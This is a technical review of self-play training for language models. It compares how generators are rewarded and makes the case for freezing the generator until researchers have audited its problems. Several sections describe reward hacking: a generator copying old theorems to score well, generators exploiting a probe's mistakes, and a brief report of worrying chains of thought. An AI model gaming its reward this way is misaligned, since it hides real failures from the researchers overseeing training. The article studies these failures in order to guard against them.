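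where $J$ is the solver's expected accuracy on a development set, a small collection of real questions with known answers. INFUSER's reward is the cosine of the angle between $\nabla J(\theta)$ and $\Delta_q$, which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model had only two weights and the development set's gradient were (3, 4). A question that moves the weights in the direction (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, with that gradient. One that moves them in the direction (4, −3) has a cosine of zero, because the effects of the two weight changes cancel.

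In each iteration, the generator reads passages from textbooks and writes questions with reference answers, and the solver takes one training step on them. The generator then receives an influence score for each question, which is computed from the update that AdamW, a common training algorithm, would make. AdamW rescales the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, so the update can point in a quite different direction from the raw gradient.

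The scores are noisy, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, even tiny chance differences become full-sized advantages. Chen and colleagues therefore train the generator with a variant that also normalises across the whole batch.

Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, INFUSER had the best average in mathematics, general reasoning, medicine and coding among the self-play methods compared, and the best score on 8 of 14 benchmarks. It improved on the starting model by more than 20% in relative terms on six of them, including AIME and SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. Its gains were also more consistent between the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models than those of the other methods.

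INFUSER has no separate check on the reference answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a passage does not guarantee that the generator's answer is right. They expect the influence score to serve as a partial check, since a question that is hard only because its reference answer is wrong should not improve the solver on real questions.

### Comparing a problem with known solutions

*CompassPlay* uses the same idea in a system with a checker. Instead of expected accuracy, it looks at how probable the solver finds a correct solution. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a generated problem $x$ with a verified solution, where a lower loss means that the solution has become more probable. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gradient for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size $\eta$ on $x$ lowers the reference loss by about $\eta\, g(x) \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$.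 The reward removes the lengths of the two gradients and keeps the angle:

$$r(x) = \frac{g(x) \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

Without that division, the generator could earn more by writing problems whose gradients are larger but point in no better direction. In one pair of runs, the run rewarded with the cosine scored 58.3 on coding and 48.1 on mathematics, while the run rewarded with the undivided product scored 56.0 and 45.2. Only problems that the solver gets right in some but not all attempts can earn the cosine reward.

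The main experiment kept Absolute Zero's Python problems and changed only the generator's reward. The reference set was 32 problems with worked solutions from the MATH training set, and neither the generator nor the solver saw them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 58.4 on coding and 50.4 on mathematics over three runs, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 under Absolute Zero's reward.

The coding gain of 1.5 points is about 3.5 times its standard error, if the runs vary independently. The mathematics gain is larger, at 2.7 points, but the runs varied so much that it is only about 1.5 times its standard error. CompassPlay's generator received a reward based on mathematics problems, while Absolute Zero's had no access to them, so one would expect CompassPlay to have some advantage in mathematics.

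CompassPlay took 95 GPU-hours per run, compared with 71 for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. When both had 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward scored 1.8 points higher on coding and 0.5 points higher on mathematics. When both had 69, CompassPlay scored 1.0 points higher on coding and 0.7 points higher on mathematics.

CompassPlay was also compared with a reimplementation of SOAR, which used 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds, more than eleven times as much per round as CompassPlay. That version of SOAR scored below the untrained model on both coding and mathematics. The accuracy comparison means little, because the reimplementation was run only once, for a short time, and differed from the original method in five ways, including making one attempt per problem where Sundaram and colleagues used 32. The difference in compute is more informative, since it results from training 16 solver copies per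 round.

#### When the generator can see the reference

In theorem proving, CompassPlay had no external set of worked proofs. The generator instead received a theorem the solver had already proved and wrote a new statement based on it. The gradient from the old proof served as the reference.

The generator learned to score well by copying the original theorem, because a close copy has nearly the same proof and therefore nearly the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible statements were close copies of their starting theorems, many with only the names changed. Under a difficulty reward, the share was below 1%. Sundaram and colleagues also found in early tests of SOAR that a generator given sample questions often copied them.

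To discourage copying, CompassPlay multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor, which is 1 minus the share of distinct tokens that the two statements have in common. The factor is zero for an exact copy. With this factor, close copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onward. Training a generator on novelty alone led to fewer proved targets than training it on the difficulty reward.

With the novelty factor, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 iterations, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 targets with CompassPlay and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. This small lead corresponds to a large saving because progress is so slow late in training that proving about 20 more theorems takes dozens of iterations. Each method ran only once, so the lead could be due to chance.

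### Replacing the solver with a prediction

Gradient scores still require the solver to attempt each problem. In software engineering, one attempt can take tens of minutes, because the solver has to explore a repository and run its tests. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) present PROPEL, a method that doesn't run the solver while training the generator.

First, an untrained generator writes a pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times. For mathematics and code, a task counts as useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of eight attempts. The researchers then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a task is useful from a language model's internal activity as it processes the task. During training, the generator receives a fixed penalty for an invalid task and the probe's score for a valid one.

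Wolf and colleagues then tested the trained generators with real attempts by the solver. The share of Python tasks in the desired range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. For bugs in repositories that neither the probe nor the generator had trained on, the share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though this result comes from a single run. PROPEL needed less than half as many solver attempts as training against the solver directly.

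PROPEL makes difficulty rewards take less compute, but its probe does not predict improvement in the solver. A puzzle that the solver can only guess, with a 20% chance of success, would count as useful about 78% of the time, so even a perfect probe would reward it. A researcher could train the probe on influence scores instead, but those might be harder to predict from a task's text.

A generator can also exploit the probe's mistakes by finding kinds of text that the probe overrates. It cannot do this by changing its own internal activity, because the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model. Wolf and colleagues found that generators trained against one fixed probe drifted towards a single topic. They reduced this drift by training several probes and using the lowest score, so that a task has to score well on all of them. A generator trained this way still produced 86% more tasks in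 the desired range than the untrained generator. They also tried retraining the probe on tasks that it had scored highly but the solver had failed.

The measured success rates show that the generator did more than exploit the probe's errors, but they come from a fixed solver. In self-play the solver improves, and a probe trained on its earlier attempts would keep rewarding tasks that have become easy. Collecting new labels would fix this but reduce the saving.

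### Giving up training without data

The main objection to rewarding improvement is that it needs real problems, which a researcher could instead use to train the solver directly. SOAR used 359 target problems with answers for MATH and 714 for HARP, INFUSER needs a development set, and CompassPlay used 32 worked solutions for its coding experiments. Absolute Zero and R-Zero claim to need no real problems.

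Sundaram and colleagues reply that direct training fails on their target problems because a solver that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) supports this with results from a different model. Of 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed to solve in 64 attempts, the vast majority gave GRPO no signal at any point in training. The paper's remedy was to show the solver part of a worked solution from DeepSeek V3.2, which requires access to a stronger model.

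Chen and colleagues make the same argument about hard targets and add that a small development set is enough because the solver never trains on it. CompassPlay's theorem-proving experiments needed target statements but no human-written proofs, because the solver's own verified proofs served as the reference.

These replies are convincing when the only available problems are too hard, but less so when easier ones exist. In SOAR's experiments, training on 128 ordinary MATH problems gave better results than training on 128 generated questions on MATH and OlympiadBench, and slightly better results on HARP, without 1,500 GPU-hours of generator training. The case for SOAR therefore depends on subjects where nobody has written easier problems, and its experiments did not include such subjects.

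Rewarding improvement also differs less from training without data than it seems to, because researchers who train without data still use real benchmarks to choose settings and to decide when training has gone on too long. Rewarding improvement uses some of that information in the training itself.

### What a generator could still exploit

A generator rewarded for progress on a development set may learn to improve the solver only on that set. The risk grows as the set shrinks, because the gradient from 32 problems reflects their particular topics and style as well as general skill. SOAR's final test used problems that had not contributed to the reward, and the questions it generated also helped on OlympiadBench, so its gains were not just overfitting. INFUSER's development set came from the science questions in SuperGPQA, so its gain on SuperGPQA is weaker evidence of general improvement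 than its gains in coding and medicine.

Hiding the development set from the generator prevents the simplest kind of copying, but the model's original training data may already have included public problems. A generator that had memorized problems close to its targets could earn a high reward by reproducing them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 60% of the official MATH training problems but only 37% of the test problems, so Sundaram and colleagues suspected that its original training had included some of the MATH training problems. They therefore drew their hard problems from the test set.

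The solver can also become more accurate without becoming better at mathematics. SOAR limits answers to 1,024 tokens, so a set of questions that taught the solver to be brief could raise its score by helping it finish more of its answers. That gain would probably disappear under a longer limit.

Short horizons create a different bias, against problems that help the solver only later. SOAR measures progress after ten updates, and INFUSER and CompassPlay estimate the effect of a single update. A problem that introduces a difficult idea may help only after hundreds more updates, so the generator would get little reward for it. The cosine also does not depend on the size of a problem's effect, so a problem that barely changes the solver can get as much reward as one that changes it a lot.

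None of these rewards falls when the solver gets worse at something the development set does not cover. A separate test set can reveal overfitting to the development problems, but not the loss of an ability that neither set measures.

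## The case for freezing the generator at first

Every generator reward described so far has a weakness that a generator could learn to exploit. As a precaution, researchers can start by prompting a language model to write problems without updating its weights, and train only the solver until they have a good reason to train the generator too.

The word "frozen" covers several arrangements, and the evidence differs for each. R-Zero's generator stays fixed while the solver trains on its questions, but the generator trains again before the next round. Other generators never train. Bailey and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind theorem prover in which a fixed Gemini model writes the practice problems. Freezing the generator at first means that it starts training only after the researchers have checked its problems.

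A generator that shares weights with the solver changes as the solver trains, even if the generator receives no reward. The CompassPlay run without a generator reward therefore does not show how a fixed generator would have performed. Freezing the generator requires a separate model or a stored copy of the starting weights.

### Why start with an untrained generator

The case for freezing the generator depends on a prompted language model already writing sensible problems. SGS gives some support for this. It prompted its generator for a lemma simpler than the target and useful for proving it, and the Guide gave the resulting statements high quality scores from the beginning. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained generator improved all four models tested.

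Small models also write many bad problems. Only 51.5% of the SGS generator's first outputs contained a statement in the required format, and about half of PasoDoble's first reference answers disagreed with GPT-5 Mini's. In INFUSER, Chen and colleagues show a question that their generator, before training, wrote from lecture notes on how ions cross membranes. The question had a wrong reference answer and cited, by number, two equations that the solver could not see. After 90 training iterations, the generator used the same notes to write a question that included the formula and had a correct answer.

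One pair of questions is weak evidence, but the gap between a strong and a weak model's scores also widened over training. GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen3-8B-Base on the untrained generator's questions and 13.6 points higher on the questions from iteration 90. Strong and weak models both fail faulty questions, so the wider gap suggests that more of the difficulty was genuine.

A frozen generator makes mistakes, but no reward encourages it to make more of them, so its questions are as likely to be ambiguous in the tenth round as in the first. In SGS, by contrast, a generator trained without the Guide eventually put an "or" in more than 80% of its conclusions.

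Even with a frozen generator, flawed problems can take up a growing share of the solver's training data. Suppose that 90 of every 100 problems are sound and 10 are ambiguous, and that a gate admits only problems the solver gets right in some rollouts and wrong in others. If half of each kind pass at first, the gate admits 45 sound problems and 5 ambiguous ones, so 10% of the training data is ambiguous. The solver then improves until only a tenth of the sound problems still give mixed results. It still splits its answers to the ambiguous problems between two readings, so half of those still pass. The gate now admits 9 sound problems and 5 ambiguous ones, so about 36% of the training data is ambiguous.

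Freezing also gives researchers time to read a sample of the problems, verify the reference answers and look for errors in the checker before training rewards a generator for exploiting those errors. A checker that mishandles one program in a thousand does little harm while such programs stay rare, but they may become common once the generator earns reward for them.

Zhao and colleagues give a safety reason for closer oversight. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero, it occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and said it showed a need for work on safety-aware training. The evidence is anecdotal, and one model was both generator and solver, so it cannot show that training the generator caused the worrying reasoning. The solver's reasoning could still change with a frozen generator, but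 the cause would be easier to trace because only the solver would be learning.

A run with a frozen generator also provides a baseline for judging later generator training. If we compared the final solver only with the untrained solver, we would credit the generator's training with everything the solver could have learned from ordinary prompted problems.

### Chasing a moving solver

Training both roles together may be unstable even when every problem is sound. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, prove that an update which raises the generator's reward can lower it once the solver has also updated. In their simplified model, each problem has a difficulty $\tau$, the solver has an ability $\phi$, and the solver succeeds with probability

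$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi - \tau)}}.$$

The generator's reward is highest when the solver's success rate is $p = 1/2$, as in R-Zero, so the best difficulty $\tau$ equals the solver's ability $\phi$. Suppose $\phi = 0$ and the generator writes problems with $\tau = 0.2$, which the solver gets right 45.0% of the time. These are slightly too hard, so an update lowers $\tau$ to 0.1 and the success rate rises to 47.5%. Training then raises $\phi$ to 0.5. The solver now gets 59.9% of the easier problems right, but it would have gotten 57.4% of the original ones right, so the generator's update left the success rate further from one half than no update would have.

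The theorem applies when the problems' difficulty lies between the solver's old ability and its new one, and the generator's step is small. Outside that range the generator's update still helps, since it makes problems harder if they were too easy for the old solver and easier if they are too hard even for the new one. Smaller solver updates narrow the range in which the reversal can happen.

The theorem concerns harm to the generator's reward, and the effect on the solver may be tiny. GRPO's total training signal is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which differs by less than 1% between success rates of 57.4% and 59.9%. The next generator update would also start from problems that are clearly too easy, so it would begin to correct the error. The theorem shows that the generator can lag behind the solver, but not that training will keep getting worse.

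Fan and colleagues looked for this lag by rerunning R-Zero. They tested the solvers from every round on the questions from each round's generator, treating DeepSeek V3.2's answers as correct. If training were stable, later generators should write harder questions and later solvers should do better on any given set. Neither pattern held consistently. The third generator's questions were harder, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Accuracy in matched rounds averaged about 44%, below the 50% they took as the generator's target.

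The low average is weak evidence of instability because R-Zero rewards 50% agreement with the solver's most common answer, and accuracy is lower than agreement when that answer is wrong. The swings in difficulty fit the theorem better, but they could also be chance differences between rounds.

PasoDoble suggests that the lag may not matter much. Its online version updates both roles together, while its offline version trains each role for several steps with the other fixed. The online version did better on four of six starting models and the offline version on two, with an average difference of about half a point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instability does not seem to be a major concern, although they want larger experiments to confirm it.

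INFUSER shows more directly that the generator's target moves as the solver trains. When Chen and colleagues fixed the solver and one batch of documents, the generator's influence score nearly doubled during training. When the solver also trained, the score dropped within about 20 iterations and then stayed just above zero. They attribute this to the solver correcting its weaknesses while the generator was still learning to target them. The solver still improved substantially, so a generator reward that stops rising does not mean self-play has failed.

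#### Training the generator first, then the solver

DARC avoids the moving target by training the two roles in separate stages:

1. The generator receives a document and a target solve rate $t$ of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question. A fixed copy of the starting model attempts it eight times. The generator earns $1 - |s - t|$, or −1 if a judge model decides that the question is not based on the document.
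2. The generator's weights then stay fixed while it writes up to 60,000 questions. The solver trains on these once, from easy to hard.

In both stages, the reference answer is the most common of eight answers from a model that can read the document. In the second stage, this model is a copy of the current solver, and the solver itself must answer without the document.

A fixed solver gives the generator a stable target, but the generator can still exploit the reward. When the target accuracy is 20%, a question the solver never gets right gets a reward of 0.8, the same as one it gets right 40% of the time. The judge checks only that the question fits the document. A question that passes can enter the solver's training data if as few as three of the eight reference attempts agree.

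Across nine benchmarks, DARC raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.9 to 52.2 and Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.9 to 56.3. The closest test of separate stages is a rerun of SPICE, which trains both roles together, using DARC's documents and prompts. DARC scored 2.0 points higher than this rerun on the smaller model and 2.4 higher on the larger one. Its lead over SPICE's originally published scores is under one point. The two systems also use different rewards and sources of answers, so the separate stages may not explain even the larger lead.

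DARC's results do not support leaving the generator untrained. DARC trains its generator before its solver, which is the reverse of freezing the generator at first. When Fan and colleagues replaced this trained generator with an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B, the solver's average score fell by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning.

The results support working from a fixed set of questions. Questions from the generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter model raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's mathematics score from 63.3 to 70.9, close to the 71.1 it reached with questions from a generator of its own size. If several models can learn from one set, researchers can justify the time to audit it carefully.

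### What permanent freezing costs

Zhang and colleagues (PasoDoble) and Huang and colleagues (R-Zero) both tested a generator frozen for the whole run. The scores below are averages over mathematics benchmarks. PasoDoble's starting score was measured after both roles had learned the required format from examples. R-Zero's score with a trained generator is from the first round. The last column gives the gain with a frozen generator as a share of the gain with a trained one.

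| System and model | Start | Frozen generator | Trained generator | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PasoDoble, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 51% |
| PasoDoble, Qwen3-0.6B | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 87% |
| PasoDoble, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 64% |
| PasoDoble, Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 84% |
| PasoDoble, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 91% |
| PasoDoble, Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 55% |
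| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 32% |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 64% |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 78% |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 41% |

The trained generator did better in all ten comparisons, which would be very unlikely if training made no difference, although several of the individual gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The frozen generator still typically produced about two-thirds of the gain.

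The frozen generator's 84% share of the trained generator's gain is probably too high, because almost any training would have produced some of that gain. In PasoDoble's experiment with random marks and a format check, Qwen3-1.7B reached 32.2. Measured from that score, the frozen generator added 3.9 points and the trained one 6.1, which lowers the share to 64%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to a frozen generator's questions no longer becoming harder and more varied, so the solver soon masters them. The amount of training data may also matter in R-Zero, because a generator rewarded for 50% agreement should write more questions that pass the gate.

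The result of the R-Zero comparison could depend on the length of training. In the R-Diverse experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 42.9 after five rounds of R-Zero, below the 44.4 it scored in that comparison with an untrained generator. These scores come from different experiments, and five rounds with an untrained generator might also have produced a low score.

#### A larger frozen generator

Chen and colleagues tested whether a larger generator could make up for not being trained. They compared INFUSER's 8-billion-parameter generator with a frozen copy of itself and with a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They also trained the solver directly on INFUSER's 800 development questions. The table gives the gains over Qwen3-8B-Base.

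| Source of training questions | Maths and physics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B generator | +7.2 | +7.2 |
| Frozen 8B generator | +2.6 | +6.0 |
| Frozen 32B generator | +3.3 | +7.5 |
| Development questions, no generator | +6.1 | +5.8 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter generator also did best on coding, while the frozen 32-billion-parameter one did best on medicine. The researchers conclude that adapting to the solver matters more for reasoning and the generator's size matters more for knowledge.

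Each row comes from one training run, and INFUSER's results vary widely between runs. Its three main runs gained 7.2, 6.8 and 2.2 points in mathematics and physics. The gain in the table matches the best run, while the worst run gained less than either frozen generator. In general reasoning, the three runs gained 6.2 points on average, hardly more than the frozen 8-billion-parameter generator's 6.0. The frozen generators' scores could be equally unrepresentative, since each comes from a single run.

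Much of the variation in mathematics scores came from how long the solver reasoned. In the weakest run, the solver's answers shrank to about 800 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that answer length predicted the mathematics score almost perfectly across six runs, three of which included extra mathematics problems. A single comparison of generators may therefore reflect answer length more than the questions.

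A badly measured reward can make a trained generator worse than a frozen one. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the frozen generator led to an average score of 33.15 across 14 benchmarks. The table shows the results of training the generator on influence scores from development sets of different sizes.

| Development questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Frozen generator | 33.15 |
| 100 | 32.14 |
| 200 | 32.41 |
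| 400 | 33.30 |
| 800 | 33.54 |

These differences are small enough to be partly chance. The best trained generator led by only 0.4 points, after the researchers had tuned its learning rate, a setting the frozen generator does not have. On the 8-billion-parameter model, changing how the update normalised the scores, or ignoring AdamW's rescaling, brought mathematics and general reasoning back to roughly the frozen generator's level. Training the generator helped more clearly with OLMo-3-7B, an instruction-tuned model, where INFUSER had the best score on 10 of 13 benchmarks.

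#### When the supply of useful problems runs out

SGS provides the longest test of a frozen generator. With one, the solver proved more targets than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone, but fewer than with a trained generator, whether or not the Guide contributed to that generator's reward. As the solver improved, fewer of the frozen generator's statements were hard enough to be worth training on, until the solver was learning almost entirely from the targets.

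The frozen generator also beat a trained generator that never saw the targets, but this is poor evidence for freezing. Bailey and colleagues describe a prompt without a target only for that trained generator, which implies that the frozen one received a target each time. Access to the targets could explain its entire lead. The generator that saw the targets and trained without the Guide is a fairer comparison, and it beat the frozen one.

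This complicates the case for freezing the generator. The unguided generator exploited its reward and ended up writing convoluted strings of alternatives, but it still helped the solver more than a generator that never learned. The score is cumulative, though, so the unguided generator may have gained its lead before its problems deteriorated.

Formatting may also explain part of the frozen generator's disadvantage. Nearly half of its outputs were unusable at the start, and it could not improve. Reinforcement learning raised the trained generator's share of usable outputs, but brief training on examples might have done the same, as it did for the Guide.

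The Guide could also be used with a frozen generator. The generator could write several statements for each target, and the system could keep only the one the Guide scored highest for quality. The Guide's mistakes would still affect which statements the solver received, but the generator would not learn to produce more statements that the Guide scores too highly.

A fixed generator may suit AlphaProof better than it suits SGS. Bailey and colleagues describe AlphaProof's method as reinforcement learning at test time, in which the prover trains while working on the problem it has to solve. The prover can stop once it finds a proof, and a large Gemini model can probably write a wider range of problems than a 7-billion-parameter one. AlphaProof therefore shows that a fixed generator can work, but not that it works better than a trained one.

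### Whether an early freeze would help

The experiments above compare generators that never train with generators that train from the start or almost from the start. They show that permanent freezing usually gives worse results. None of them tests a generator that is frozen at first and trained later, so they don't show whether a temporary freeze also gives worse results.

In SGS, the frozen generator ran out of useful statements gradually, and the unguided generator's problems took millions of outputs to deteriorate. A short freeze would therefore probably have done little harm, but also prevented little deterioration. The benefit should be larger when the checker is unreliable. Pu and colleagues rewarded solvers for agreement, and without a gate, the solvers were agreeing on wrong answers within about 200 steps.

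Freezing the generator at first can expose errors that already exist, but researchers would have to keep auditing after it starts to learn. An audit of an untrained generator cannot reveal every fault that a reward will encourage. In CompassPlay's theorem-proving experiments, for example, the generator copied old theorems heavily only when copying increased its reward. Training can also go wrong after a stable start. Pu and colleagues' solver lost accuracy when they loosened the gate after 150 stable steps.

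### A possible schedule for unfreezing

The schedule below is a proposal, not a tested method, and its thresholds are judgements that a researcher would need to adjust.

While the generator is frozen, the system calculates each problem's reward but doesn't use it for training. Researchers then audit a random sample as well as the problems with the highest rewards, because training would make those kinds of problems more common. A random sample alone could be misleading. In PasoDoble, for example, wrong reference answers were most common on questions the solver almost always failed.

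Even a low rate of wrong references can have a large effect on the reward. In the earlier example, the solver is right on 90% of problems and matches a wrong reference 5% of the time. The table shows how much of the generator's total reward would then come from problems with wrong references.

| Wrong references | Share of reward, raw error | Share of reward, Absolute Zero with 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
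| 5% | 33% | 13% |
| 10% | 51% | 24% |

Training of the generator would begin only when all three of these conditions held:

| Measurement | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generated problems that pass the validity checks | at least 50% in two successive samples | improve the prompt or train on examples of the format |
| Correct reference answers, among admitted problems and among those with the highest calculated rewards | at least 90% in each group, after allowing for sampling error | fix the checker or the source of answers |
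| Valid problems with both right and wrong rollouts | half the starting share or less | keep the generator frozen |

The audit needs a fairly large sample. If 190 of 200 answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 98%, so the group passes. If 184 are correct, the interval runs from about 88% to 96%, and the true rate could be below the threshold. Humans should check at least some of the answers, since the two models that checked R-Zero's references gave quite different figures. R-Zero would fail this condition from its first round, when at most 79% of its references were correct. Its solver still improved for three rounds, so the threshold is conservative.

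A frozen generator becomes less efficient as the share of valid problems with mixed results falls. If the share is 40%, finding 128 of these problems takes about 320 valid problems and 2,560 attempts. If it falls to 20%, both numbers double. New documents or targets might restore the supply with fewer resources than training the generator, so researchers should try those first.

They should also check why the share fell. If the solver now gets most of the old problems right every time, the generator's problems have become too easy for it. If its average accuracy has not changed but its solve rates on individual problems have moved to 0 or 1, it has probably stopped varying its answers, as happened in SGS with CISPO, and training the generator would not help.

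When the conditions hold, the researchers can copy the solver and continue two runs with equal compute, one with the frozen generator and one with a generator that is being trained. They could at first reward the second generator only for passing the checks, which worked almost as well as a solve-rate reward for Wei and colleagues. They would continue the audits and return to the last generator that passed if accuracy fell below 90%.

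One run with a trained generator and one with a frozen generator could reveal a collapse but not a small benefit from training. PasoDoble's trained generators beat its frozen ones by 2.4 points on average. If mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, as in CompassPlay, three runs of each kind would probably detect a 2.4-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference with similar confidence would take about 15 runs of each kind, although runs that branch from the same solver may vary less.
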